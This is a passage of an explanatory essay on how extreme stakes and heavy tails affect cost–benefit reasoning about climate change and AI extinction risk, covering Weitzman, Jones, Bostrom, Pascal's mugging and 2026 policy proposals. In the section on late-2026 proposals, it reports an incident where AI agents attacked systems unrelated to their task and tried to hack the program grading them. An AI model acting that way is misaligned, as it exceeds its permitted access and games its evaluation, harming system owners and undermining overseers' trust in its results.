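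If emissions cuts can make extreme warming improbable enough, they raise $g$ past the threshold and a best policy exists. Otherwise, every policy has the same infinite expected loss, and expected utility can't rank them. Millner thinks existing research can't rule out this second case. His extension answers the critics on their own terms, but it gives no guidance on policy in the second case.

### Where the heavy tail comes from

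Critics in the second group question the prior. Millner agrees that Weitzman gives no good reason why beliefs about consumption growth should start from $s^{-k}$. He says that the principle of maximum entropy, another standard method, leads to an exponential prior and a thin tail. That tail falls faster than any power of $y$, but not fast enough to make the price finite. If growth is normally distributed, the price for a given $s$ grows like $\exp(\eta^2s^2/2)$, which is faster than an exponential prior falls. For the price to be finite, the prior on $s$ would have to fall roughly as fast as a bell curve, so people would need to be very confident beforehand that $s$ isn't large.

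A physical argument also supports heavy tails. Doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2°C if nothing else changed, but melting ice and other feedbacks amplify this to $1.2/(1-f)$, where $f$ is the total strength of the feedbacks. The warming is 3.4°C at $f = 0.65$, 12°C at $f = 0.9$ and 24°C at $f = 0.95$. If uncertainty about $f$ follows a bell curve, the distribution of warming therefore has a heavy upper tail.

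However, the most extreme warming would take the longest to arrive. In a simple model that Millner presents, the temperature at any given date has an upper limit, no matter how high the climate sensitivity is. But he argues that standard damage formulas are unrealistic at high temperatures, because they leave some consumption even when the average temperature reaches the boiling point of blood. If consumption reaches zero at some temperature, and there is any chance of getting that hot, the expected loss is infinite for $\eta \ge 1$.

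This makes the expected loss infinite again, but now because one outcome has an infinite loss, as in the earlier case, which doesn't require a heavy tail. The argument then depends entirely on the claim that zero consumption is infinitely bad.

There is little evidence about the tail. In 2021 Conte and Kelly knew of no study that had tested whether the upper tail of estimated climate sensitivity falls exponentially or more slowly. There is even less evidence for consumption, because almost nothing is known about how economies would cope with warming of 7°C or more. Conte and Kelly also found nothing that contradicts a heavy tail.

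Hurricanes suggest that harm can have a heavier tail than its physical cause. Conte and Kelly note that the strongest hurricane on record had a central pressure only about 1% lower than the previous record, which is typical of a thin tail. By contrast, a thin-tailed normal distribution fitted to US hurricane damages gives a storm a 1% chance of costing more than $31.1 billion, but three of the 71 storms up to 2017 cost more than that.

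### Changing the utility function

The third kind of criticism is the most damaging. Nordhaus considers an asteroid that humanity could deflect for $10 trillion. Under the usual utility function, people should pay this even if the chance of impact is $10^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. Hardly anyone would accept that conclusion, and it follows from the utility function rather than from climate science or the tails of distributions.

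In *Economics meets statistics*, Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues (2013) argue that the theorem depends on an invalid combination of a utility function and a distribution. They show that, under common assumptions about risk aversion, the price of a guaranteed unit of future consumption is finite for every distribution only if the value of an extra unit stays finite at zero consumption. They propose a "Pareto" utility function that meets this condition and behaves much like the usual one at ordinary levels of consumption. With their parameters, an extra unit is worth about 56 times as much at zero consumption as at today's level.

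Ikefuji and colleagues then put this function into a simplified version of DICE. When they changed the economic shocks from normal to heavy-tailed, a catastrophe that leaves half the world in extreme poverty became about 43,000 times as likely. But the best policy hardly changed, and in both cases the planner should cut current emissions by 9.1%.

Weitzman had already answered proposals of this kind in his 2009 article. He argued that changing the utility function removes the infinity, but that the result may then depend on a number that nobody knows how to choose. The factor of 56 is an example. Ikefuji and colleagues chose their parameters to match the usual function near today's consumption, which gives no information about how bad it would be to have almost nothing. Their stable policy also depends on how the shock enters the model. The shock multiplies output by a random factor whose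 distribution is the same at every temperature, so cutting emissions doesn't make an extreme shock less likely.

Millner suggests another function, with a parameter $\nu$ that keeps the value of an extra unit of consumption finite when consumption is zero. At $\eta = 4$, an extra unit at zero consumption is worth 2.4 times as much as a unit today if $\nu = 1$, and about 4 billion times as much if $\nu = 0.001$. For one very heavy-tailed distribution, the price of a sure future unit differs by a factor of about 100 million between these two values of $\nu$, but it barely changes as $\nu$ increases above 1. Conte and Kelly report that some empirical estimates of $\nu$ are far above 1 and others are negative, so it's unclear which range applies.

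Asking people about their own preferences might not settle the dispute. Millner describes a society where nobody considers zero consumption infinitely bad, yet the total loss is infinite because a tiny fraction of people are extremely averse to risk. He also notes that Weitzman's model in effect averages the well-being of whoever is alive, even though a collapse in consumption would kill many people. If society instead adds up how far each person's well-being is above some minimum, outcomes with almost no survivors count for much less, and the expected loss may be finite. An empty world then counts as zero, which is bad only compared with the good lives people could have lived.

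### Was the infinity a finding about the world?

None of the main participants thinks society should spend everything on preventing climate change. Weitzman describes the infinite limit as a formal way of saying that uncertainty about extremes can outweigh everything else in a cost–benefit analysis. Nordhaus found no convincing case where the theorem applies, but accepted it as a reason to check the tails carefully. The critics are right about the infinity itself. Economists adopted the usual utility function because it works well at ordinary levels of consumption, but the theorem depends on how the function behaves near zero consumption, where nobody has tested it.

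Weitzman's practical warning is harder to dismiss, because models with finite expected losses can also depend heavily on assumptions about the worst outcomes. In one model that Conte and Kelly compare, people would pay 3% to 5% of consumption to avoid all climate damage, whether the highest possible warming is 20°C or 50°C, but the model assumes that 11°C of warming costs only 20% of output. In another, people would pay 10% of consumption a year if consumption can't fall below 0.5% of its current level, and 99% if it can fall to a ten-millionth of its current level.

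In DICE, eliminating carbon emissions would cost about 7.4% of world output, according to a 2017 estimate that Conte and Kelly cite. Someone willing to pay 10% to remove the risk would therefore recommend the same policy, zero emissions, as someone willing to pay 99%. A policymaker may not need to know which figure is right, only whether removing the risk is worth more or less than 7.4%. For any finite loss, that depends on how likely the catastrophe is.

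## Does the case for precaution about AI extinction depend on extreme stakes?

Suppose a precaution costs $C$ and would prevent a loss $L$ that otherwise has probability $p$. The precaution is worth taking when $pL$ is greater than $C$, which means

$$p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

If the loss is 1,000 times the cost, the threshold is 0.1%. A government that puts the risk of human extinction from AI at 1% should then take the precaution, and one that puts it at 0.01% should not. The threshold falls as the loss grows:

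| Loss divided by cost | Lowest probability that justifies the precaution |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | One in a million |
| Infinite | Anything above zero |

With an infinite loss, a forecast makes no difference to the decision unless it is exactly zero.

The threshold also approaches zero when the precaution imposes almost no burden. A family can justify buying a smoke alarm without a forecast because the alarm is inexpensive, even though the house has finite value. Someone who recommends a precaution without giving a probability may be assuming a vast loss, or only a small burden.

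Most precautions reduce a risk without eliminating it. If a precaution lowers the probability of the loss by $\Delta$, it is worth taking when $\Delta > C/L$. A 50% risk doesn't justify an expensive precaution that would leave the risk at 50%.

### Counting only people now alive

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) shows that ordinary stakes can justify substantial precaution. He starts from the value that US agencies place on preventing a death, about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the roughly $85,000 that the US economy produces per person in a year. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

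Jones' model has a single decision. People with income $y$ spend $x$ on reducing the risk and consume the rest, $c = y - x$. At the end of the period, humanity goes extinct with probability $\delta(x)$. If it survives, people enjoy the rest of their lives, worth $V$. They choose $x$ to maximize

$$u(c) + (1-\delta(x))\,\beta V,$$

where $u$ is the well-being from consumption and $\beta$ discounts the future. At the best level of spending, the last dollar reduces well-being today by exactly as much as it raises the expected value of the future. The model uses these baseline assumptions:

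- Without any spending, the risk of extinction is 1%, and it comes once, after ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending one full year's output would remove half of the removable part.
- An average American's remaining life is worth 180 times a year's consumption.
- Future generations count for nothing.

With these values, people should spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The utility function is the same kind that produces the infinite price in Weitzman's climate model, with the same risk aversion of 2. But here the loss from extinction is the rest of people's lives, which has a finite value.

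The answer therefore depends heavily on the forecast. The next table gives the solutions to Jones' equation for several levels of risk. In the last column, the value of life is multiplied by a million to simulate an astronomical loss.

| Risk without spending | Best share of output to spend | Best share if life is worth a million times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0 | 89.3% |
| 0.1% | 0 | 95.8% |
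| 1% | 15.8% | 98.5% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 99.5% |

At the ordinary value of life, the best share is zero for any risk below about 0.24%. At the inflated value, a thousandfold difference in risk changes the share by only about ten percentage points, so we can infer little about the risk from the share, as in Weitzman's calculation.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with other assumptions, drawing the risk evenly from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending to reduce the risk averaged 8.1% of output and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations. The best level was zero in a third of them, mostly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

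The assumptions about what spending achieves are the weakest part of the calculation, because nobody has measured how much extinction risk a billion dollars removes. If spending a year's output would remove 20% of the removable risk instead of half, the best share falls to 7.2%. If only 20% of the risk is removable, it falls to 5.9%. If both are true, the best share is zero, partly because the formula doesn't allow for a few cheap projects that are much more effective than the rest.

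The model assumes that AI will be developed anyway, so precaution costs only money. A ban would also give up AI's benefits, which could include longer lives. Jones found in earlier work that relatively large extinction risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality. For example, suppose a person has 40 years left to live, and medicine developed with AI would raise that to 45. If they care only about their life expectancy, they should accept up to an 11% chance of immediate extinction, because an 89% chance of 45 years averages about 40 years. In this example, a 5% risk justifies a lot of spending on safety but not giving up the technology.

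### The size of the future

Counting future generations changes the calculation far more than any dispute over the value of a life. The best-known argument of this kind comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If Earth can support a billion people at a time for another billion years, there could be $10^{16}$ future lives of normal length. Lowering the risk of extinction by one chance in 100 million would then be worth 100 million lives in expectation. Bostrom's figures for a civilization that spreads through space are larger by dozens of orders of magnitude.

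At $10 million per life, $10^{16}$ lives are worth $10^{23}$ dollars. The world produces roughly $10^{14}$ dollars of goods and services a year, so giving up a year's output would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than one in a billion, a difference too small for any survey of experts to measure.

Bostrom also applied the argument to delay, writing in 2003 that reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying humanity's expansion into space by more than 10 million years. In Jones' model, where a life is worth 180 years of consumption, the same reduction is worth about 1.8 years of consumption. Bostrom and Jones both think the risk deserves much more attention, but only Bostrom's figure would justify almost any delay.

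Even with astronomical stakes, probabilities matter when every option carries some risk of extinction. If one policy lowers the risk by 0.2 percentage points and another lowers it by 0.1, the first is better whatever the size of the loss $L$, because $L$ multiplies both figures. This fits Bostrom's rule of thumb to maximize the probability that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe. Someone following the rule needs forecasts of how each policy changes the risk, but has little need to compare that risk with ordinary losses.

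The argument also requires the danger to be temporary. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% in every century, forever. Humanity can then expect to survive nine more centuries. Removing all of this century's risk would raise that to ten, a gain of only one century. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous can expect an enormous future only if they also expect the danger to fall later to almost nothing. Some economists do expect this, and Jones cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell on a "time of perils", in which people are advanced enough to face high risks but not yet rich enough to spend sufficiently on reducing them.

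### Is concern about AI a Pascal's mugging?

Arguments from astronomical stakes face an objection called "Pascal's mugging", a name coined by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magical powers to do enormous good in return. You think this is almost certainly false, so the stranger promises a benefit so large that, even multiplied by your tiny probability, it is worth more than the wallet. If you always maximize expected value, anyone who names a big enough number can take your money. The name refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that people should believe in God because any chance of an infinite reward outweighs a finite loss.

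Critics say that people who worry about extinction from AI have fallen for the same trick, giving up real benefits because of a tiny chance of a vast loss. One reply is that the people who worry most don't think the chance is tiny. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works. It argues that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers use anything like current methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in every field. If the probability of extinction is above one half, a precaution that removes the risk is worthwhile whenever the benefits given up are worth less than half of what extinction would destroy, so the argument doesn't need to count trillions of future people.

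Others give lower figures that are still far from tiny. Bensinger and colleagues quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years a reasonable number and on another occasion put the risk above 50%. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% within a decade. The median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are also a few percent or more. Homeowners insure against fires that have well under a 1% chance of happening in any year, and nobody considers that a case of Pascal's mugging.

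This reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because a high risk of disaster doesn't mean that a particular action is likely to prevent it. Suppose the levee has a 50% chance of failing tonight, and a stranger offers to hold it up with a spell in exchange for your wallet. The offer is still a mugging, because its value depends on $\Delta$, the amount by which paying the stranger lowers the risk, and $\Delta$ is close to zero.

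The answer therefore depends on who is acting. If a treaty between governments would lower the risk from 5% to 3%, it has a one-in-50 chance of preventing extinction, which is far too high to be Pascalian. An individual has much less influence. If 10,000 researchers together lower the risk by one percentage point, each has, on average, a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction. With 8 billion people alive, each researcher saves 8,000 lives in expectation, without counting anyone not yet born.

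People often act on chances like one in a million. They vote in large elections despite having a tiny chance of deciding the result, and airline pilots train for emergencies that most of them will never face. If every researcher decided that one in a million was too small to act on, the group would give up the whole percentage point. Whether people should ignore some probabilities altogether is a separate question.

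The more important difference between the researcher and the stranger is evidence. An election has a known number of voters, and polls show roughly how close it is. The stranger offers no evidence. The researcher's evidence falls in between, because nobody knows whether the 10,000 researchers lower the risk by one percentage point, by a hundredth of a point, or not at all.

Some work meant to reduce the risk of extinction might raise it, for instance by making AI systems more useful and so speeding up their development. Suppose a project has three chances in a million of preventing extinction and two in a million of causing it. On balance, it lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. If the chance of causing extinction is really four in a million, the project does more harm than good. Larger stakes don't help determine which is the case, because they multiply the possible harm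 as much as the possible benefit.

### Estimating the risk without the stakes

Philosophers have tried to estimate the probability without relying on the size of the loss. In *AI Survival Stories*, the starting point of a 2025 exchange in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask how humanity could survive the development of AI. They describe four ways:

1. Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
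2. Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
3. Extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals don't lead them to destroy humanity.
4. Some systems do have such goals, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

Each possibility acts as a layer of protection, and humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The probability of that is the chance that the first layer fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails given that the first has failed, and so on. If the chance of failure is the same at every step, the results are:

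| Chance that each layer fails | Chance that all four fail |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% |
| 18% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 90% | 66% |

An optimist who puts the total risk below 0.1% has to believe that each layer has at least an 82% chance of working, even if all the earlier ones have failed. Cappelen and colleagues argue that this much confidence is unreasonable. Huge investments make a scientific barrier to AI progress unlikely, a ban would need worldwide agreement even though every country gains from AI, and AI systems may compete with people for resources. Detecting and disabling dangerous systems would have to work almost perfectly for a very long time, because small risks accumulate.

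None of these reasons depends on how bad extinction would be, so someone who thought it only mildly unfortunate could accept the same estimate. But the estimate isn't comparable with most published figures, because Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years and count a lasting loss of human autonomy as well as extinction. The total risk over that period could be high even if the risk in the next decade is low.

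Dividing up the question differently can also change the answer. The philosopher Leonard Dung pointed out that there may be other ways to survive, such as well-behaved AI systems restraining dangerous ones. A fifth layer with a 50% chance of failing would cut the 6% in the table to 3%. In their replies, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree that their method gives an upper limit in principle, but doubt that they have missed much. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the usual reasons for staying away. The friend could have some other reason, but probably doesn't. This comparison makes their list seem more reliable than it is, because people have much experience of parties and none of living alongside extremely powerful AI.

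Another respondent, Grossi, would raise the estimate because the model may be wrong. Suppose an optimist's reasoning gives a risk of 0.01%, but they see a 5% chance that the reasoning is mistaken, and would put the risk at 10% if it were. Their overall estimate is then about 0.5%, roughly 50 times the original. This is a reason to change the forecast itself, unlike the weight that a frightened forecaster might add out of caution. The same correction can also lower an estimate, and would take a pessimist from 90% to 86%.

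### Judging one step at a time

Even a high total risk may not trigger the precautionary principle, which allows action against serious threats before the evidence is complete. In the same exchange, Vredenburgh argues that the principle might not require, or even permit, a ban on dangerous AI, because decision makers can apply it to one choice at a time. Each new system may add very little risk while bringing clear benefits, so no single decision is dangerous enough for the principle to apply.

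Suppose regulators act only when a decision carries at least a 1% chance of catastrophe, and companies release 1,000 systems that each carry a 0.005% chance. Each release is far below the threshold, but together they carry a risk of almost 5%. Regulators would therefore intervene if they considered all the releases together, but not if they considered each one separately. Vredenburgh sees nothing in the principle to determine which approach is right, and expects politicians to prefer the short-term view, as they have with climate change.

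The problem comes from acting only when the probability reaches a fixed threshold. A regulator who compares expected losses with benefits reaches nearly the same conclusion whether she considers one release or a thousand together, because a thousand releases carry about a thousand times the risk of one and, if they are equally useful, a thousand times the benefit. Treating extinction as an infinite loss would also remove the problem, since it would make every release unacceptable, but it would also make every alternative with any risk of extinction unacceptable.

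Vredenburgh adds that some risks build up as organizations come to depend on interconnected AI systems. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks gradually reduced their cash reserves, and the system looked sound until it reached a tipping point. If AI risk is similar, a forecast for a single system would miss most of the danger. Central banks now test how the whole financial system would cope with a sudden shock, and Vredenburgh would like comparable tests of how vulnerable society is to AI.

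### When the probabilities are unreliable

All of these comparisons need a probability of extinction from AI. In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of this risk are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate the path of an asteroid. Forecasters of AI extinction have no past cases and no well-tested theory, so they must rely on personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor saw little evidence that anyone can judge this risk well, even people who are good at forecasting ordinary events.

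This is a serious objection, but a rough probability can still be enough. If the loss is 1,000 times the cost of a precaution, the precaution is worthwhile at any risk above 0.1%, so it doesn't matter whether the risk is 1% or 50%. The unreliability matters when the plausible range includes that threshold, say from 0.001% to 10%. Someone could then assume a loss so large that even the lowest estimate would justify the precaution, but that would make the estimates irrelevant and give the skeptics another reason to call the argument a Pascal's mugging.

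Narayanan and Kapoor instead preferred policies that would help even if the risk of extinction were negligible. Better defenses against cyberattacks, for example, protect people from human criminals as well as from AI. If a policy's other benefits at least match its drawbacks, no forecast of extinction is needed to justify it. In their later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species.

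Their position has since developed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of human and organizational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. They want a broad set of defenses against AI risks, and call society's resilience the most neglected. They also take seriously the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

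Most tests of AI research ability use tasks with answers that are easy to check. Kapoor and colleagues instead give AI agents open-ended research projects. In their first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that the agents produced. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models. A series of these results can show whether one of the steps that many forecasts rely on is happening. Those forecasts have lacked this kind of evidence, although it can't give the probability of extinction.

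The approach is limited because policies whose benefits outweigh their drawbacks usually require little sacrifice. A government that halted AI development for several years would give up large benefits, which would be hard to justify if the risk were negligible. For precautions that require large sacrifices, someone still has to judge whether the risk is above the threshold.

### What the proposals of late 2026 rest on

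In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed slowing AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. The second is an incident in which a large group of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei does not give a probability of extinction as a reason.

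The incident did little damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, with worse to follow if AI becomes more powerful without safeguards. The case for precaution requires some probability of a large loss, but the loss doesn't have to be as extreme as extinction. If the damage were $300 billion, a 1% chance of it would justify spending up to $3 billion to prevent it.

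Amodei also explains that he thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about how to control dangerous ones. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is an argument about $\Delta$, the difference a delay would make, and it could justify waiting now even if the risk of catastrophe were no higher than in 2023.

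In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on what developers and governments do, so he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with fixed odds. He also announces that Anthropic has delayed training its next model. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay is at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay.

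The stated reason for the delay is therefore an unmet safety standard, not a forecast or a worst case. A company can follow such a standard without agreeing on a probability, but it needs some view of the risk to decide how strict to make it. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He still opposes stopping altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He sees serious dangers in both stopping and continuing, so the worst case for either one wouldn't settle the question for him.

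In the same month as Amodei's first essay, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. People who break the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison, which the bill's summary compares to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

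The ban depends on what a system could do, regardless of how likely it is to do it or what benefits it might bring. This is close to worst-case reasoning, as is the language around the bill. The headline of Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) quotes a warning that superintelligence "could kill countless numbers of people". But laws rarely include the probabilities behind them, and a legislator who thought catastrophe was likely could write the same ban.

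The bill would pause development of other advanced systems until a new federal agency has set safety rules, and developers would then need the agency's approval to deploy them. An agency that reviews systems one by one can consider how likely each is to cause harm. Forecasts could therefore still influence its decisions, but they couldn't affect the permanent ban unless Congress changed the law.

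*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes two supporters of the bill who work at AI companies and argue for it differently. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, objected to gambling on a technology that could turn out very well or very badly. Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind, called an existential catastrophe the most likely result of the current path. If new evidence put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, Scholz's stated reason for the ban would no longer hold, but Uribe's would be almost unaffected.

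## Can the loss or the forecast be bounded so that the figure stays informative?

An infinite loss makes every positive probability of extinction count the same, and a very steep penalty pushes every forecast toward the worst case. A forecaster could avoid both problems by limiting the outcomes, the loss, or the asymmetry, or by ignoring probabilities below some threshold. Any of these limits can produce a finite figure, but that figure often depends mostly on the limit chosen. Reporting the credence and leaving the stakes to whoever chooses the action works better, although scientists can't keep the stakes out of their work entirely.

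### Capping the outcome

Under a heavy tail, LINEX loss has no optimal forecast at any positive $a$. Removing all outcomes above some level $M$ restores one. Suppose a forecaster thinks a disaster will cost at least 1 billion dollars, and will cost more than $y$ billion with probability $1/y^2$. The mean is 2 billion. If the forecaster cuts the tail at $M$ and rescales the rest to total 1, then with $a = 1$ per billion dollars the average in the LINEX formula is

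$$E[e^Y] = \frac{1}{1-1/M^2}\int_1^M \frac{2e^y}{y^3}\,dy.$$

When $M$ is large, almost all of this integral comes from costs within a few billion dollars of the cap, and taking the logarithm gives

$$f^* \approx M - 3\ln M + \ln 2.$$

For a cap of 100, that is $100 - 13.8 + 0.7 = 86.9$. Other caps give these forecasts, in billions of dollars:

| Cap | Mean | Forecast, $a = 0.01$ | Forecast, $a = 1$ |
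|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.82 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 2.01 | 86.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 2.71 | 980 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 7,770 | 9,973 |

Costs between 100 and 1,000 billion have a total probability of about one in 10,000. Including them barely changes the mean, but at $a = 1$ it multiplies the forecast by 11.

The shape of the tail matters much less than the cap. If the probability of exceeding $y$ fell like $1/y^3$ instead, with the cap still at 100, a cost above 50 billion would be about 43 times less likely, but the forecast would fall only from 86.9 to 82.7. Even a forecaster who gives the cap of 1,000 one chance in a million, and the cap of 100 the rest, should report 966.

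Some caps rest on known limits. For example, a disaster can't kill more people than there are. But a correct cap only guarantees that an optimal forecast exists. If the penalty for underprediction is steep, the forecast is still close to the cap and gives little information about probability. Weitzman's floor under consumption is also such a cap, and the price he calculated depended on it in the same way.

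### Ignoring small probabilities

Instead of capping the outcome, the forecaster could ignore outcomes whose probability falls below a chosen threshold. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that people should neglect cases with a very small probability. *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton, 2019) defends the same idea, arguing that in some situations people who always maximize expected utility will very likely end up needlessly poor and close to death.

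In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen describes several proposed thresholds for ignoring small probabilities. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because reasonable people ignore that risk. The mathematician Condorcet chose one in 144,768, and Monton suggests one in 2 quadrillion.

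These thresholds lead to very different forecasts. In the invented town, the dam upstream has a one-in-a-million chance of failing. As $a$ grows, the forecast approaches 46 feet under Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold and 60 feet under Monton's. For the disaster costs, ignoring the highest outcomes with a total probability of $\varepsilon$ is the same as capping the cost at $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ billion dollars. Buffon's threshold gives a cap of 100 billion dollars and a forecast of 87 billion. The forecast is about 363 billion under Condorcet's threshold and about 45 million billion, or roughly 450 years of world output, under Monton's.

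Whether a risk falls below a threshold also depends on how someone divides up events. Suppose the chance of human extinction this century is 10%, spread evenly over time. The chance in any one hour is about one in 9 million, which is below Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds. The chance in any one microsecond is below Monton's. Kosonen says it would be mad to ignore a high total risk on this basis, but finds it hard to see how the simplest version of the rule avoids doing so. Grouping outcomes of equal value doesn't fully solve the problem, because each extra second before extinction could add a little value.

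*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a more careful version called tail discounting. It ranks all outcomes from worst to best and ignores those at either end whose combined probability is below the threshold, except to break ties. Splitting an event into hours no longer matters, because the pieces stay next to each other in the ranking. Kosonen points out that this version probably wouldn't ignore even a very unlikely extinction if worse outcomes are likely enough. But if the question is only whether extinction will happen, extinction is at one end of the ranking, and the rule ignores it whenever its probability is below the threshold.

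Tail discounting also has problems. Kosonen notes that a clever trader could get its followers to pay for something they could have kept for free. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise way of ignoring small probabilities leads either to the same obsession with tiny chances or to cyclic preferences, where a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't help. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, concludes that ignoring even extremely remote possibilities seriously damages a person's ability to decide rationally.

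The rule can also stop people from preventing a disaster together. Under Buffon's threshold, each of the 10,000 researchers in the earlier example should ignore their one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction. Kosonen makes the same point with many asteroid defense systems, each with a tiny chance of hitting an approaching asteroid. If their operators all ignore that chance, the asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth. A rule that took everyone's choices into account would avoid this, but it would no longer justify ignoring the risk.

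Even a reported probability far below the threshold may not be safe to ignore, because the reasoning behind it may be wrong. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) consider a reported one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe. If there is a 0.1% chance that the reasoning is flawed and the risk is actually 1%, the overall probability rises to about one in 100,000, which is above Condorcet's threshold.

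Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down* lists the arbitrariness of the threshold among four objections to rounding small probabilities down to zero, and argues that how the objections apply depends on the kind of uncertainty. A roulette wheel has a known chance of landing on 12, one in 38, whereas nobody has a well-tested model of human extinction. It's reasonable to distrust a weak model's estimate of, say, one in a trillion, but the true probability could be higher as well as lower, so distrust alone is no reason to replace the estimate with zero.

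### Capping the loss

Wen and Levy proposed a bounded version of LINEX loss in 2001. If $L$ is the ordinary LINEX loss and $K$ is the ceiling, the bounded loss is

$$\frac{L}{1+L/K}.$$

The bounded loss is close to $L$ when $L$ is small and approaches $K$ as $L$ grows. Pettit and Islam (2013), in *Bayesian sample size determination for the bounded linex loss function*, note that the expected bounded loss always exists, unlike the expected ordinary LINEX loss. They used simulation to find the best sample size under the bounded loss because their equations had no exact solution.

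With $a = 1$ and $b = 1$, the disaster that has probability $1/y^2$ of costing more than $y$ billion dollars now has an optimal forecast even without a cap on its cost. The forecast is about 6 billion dollars when $K$ is 1,000, 112 billion when $K$ is a million, and 1,239 billion when $K$ is a billion. The ceiling $K$ still determines the forecast, but when $K$ is large, the forecast grows only roughly in proportion to the cube root of $K$.

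For a yes/no event and a steep penalty, the ceiling has a different effect. These are the best reports at $a = 100$:

| Credence | Ceiling $1{,}000b$ | Ceiling $1{,}000{,}000b$ | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| 1% | 0.000 | 0.954 | 0.954 |
| 0.1% | 0.000 | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| One in a million | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.862 |

The report is nearly zero until the credence passes a threshold, then jumps above 0.9. The threshold is about 8% with the lower ceiling and about one in 11,000 with the higher one. A reader who sees a rounded report learns little more than which side of the threshold the credence is on. This is better than a report that is near 1 for almost every credence. It may be enough for a reader with one decision to make, although whoever chooses $K$ has already made most of that decision.

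The idea of a ceiling goes back to the St. Petersburg game, an 18th-century gambling puzzle. A player flips a coin until it lands heads and wins 2 ducats if that takes one flip, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible number of flips adds 1 ducat to the expected prize, so the expected prize is infinite, yet few people would pay much to play. The mathematician Gabriel Cramer suggested in 1728 that money beyond some limit has no further value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains why this makes the expected value finite. If the limit is $2^m$ ducats, the game is worth $m + 1$ ducats, which is 21 for a limit of about a million and 31 for a limit of about a billion.

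In this game the choice of limit hardly matters. Raising it a thousandfold adds only 10 ducats, because the probability of each prize falls exactly as fast as the prize grows. Under LINEX loss with a heavy tail, the loss grows much faster than the probability falls, so the choice of limit matters a great deal.

### The price of a limit

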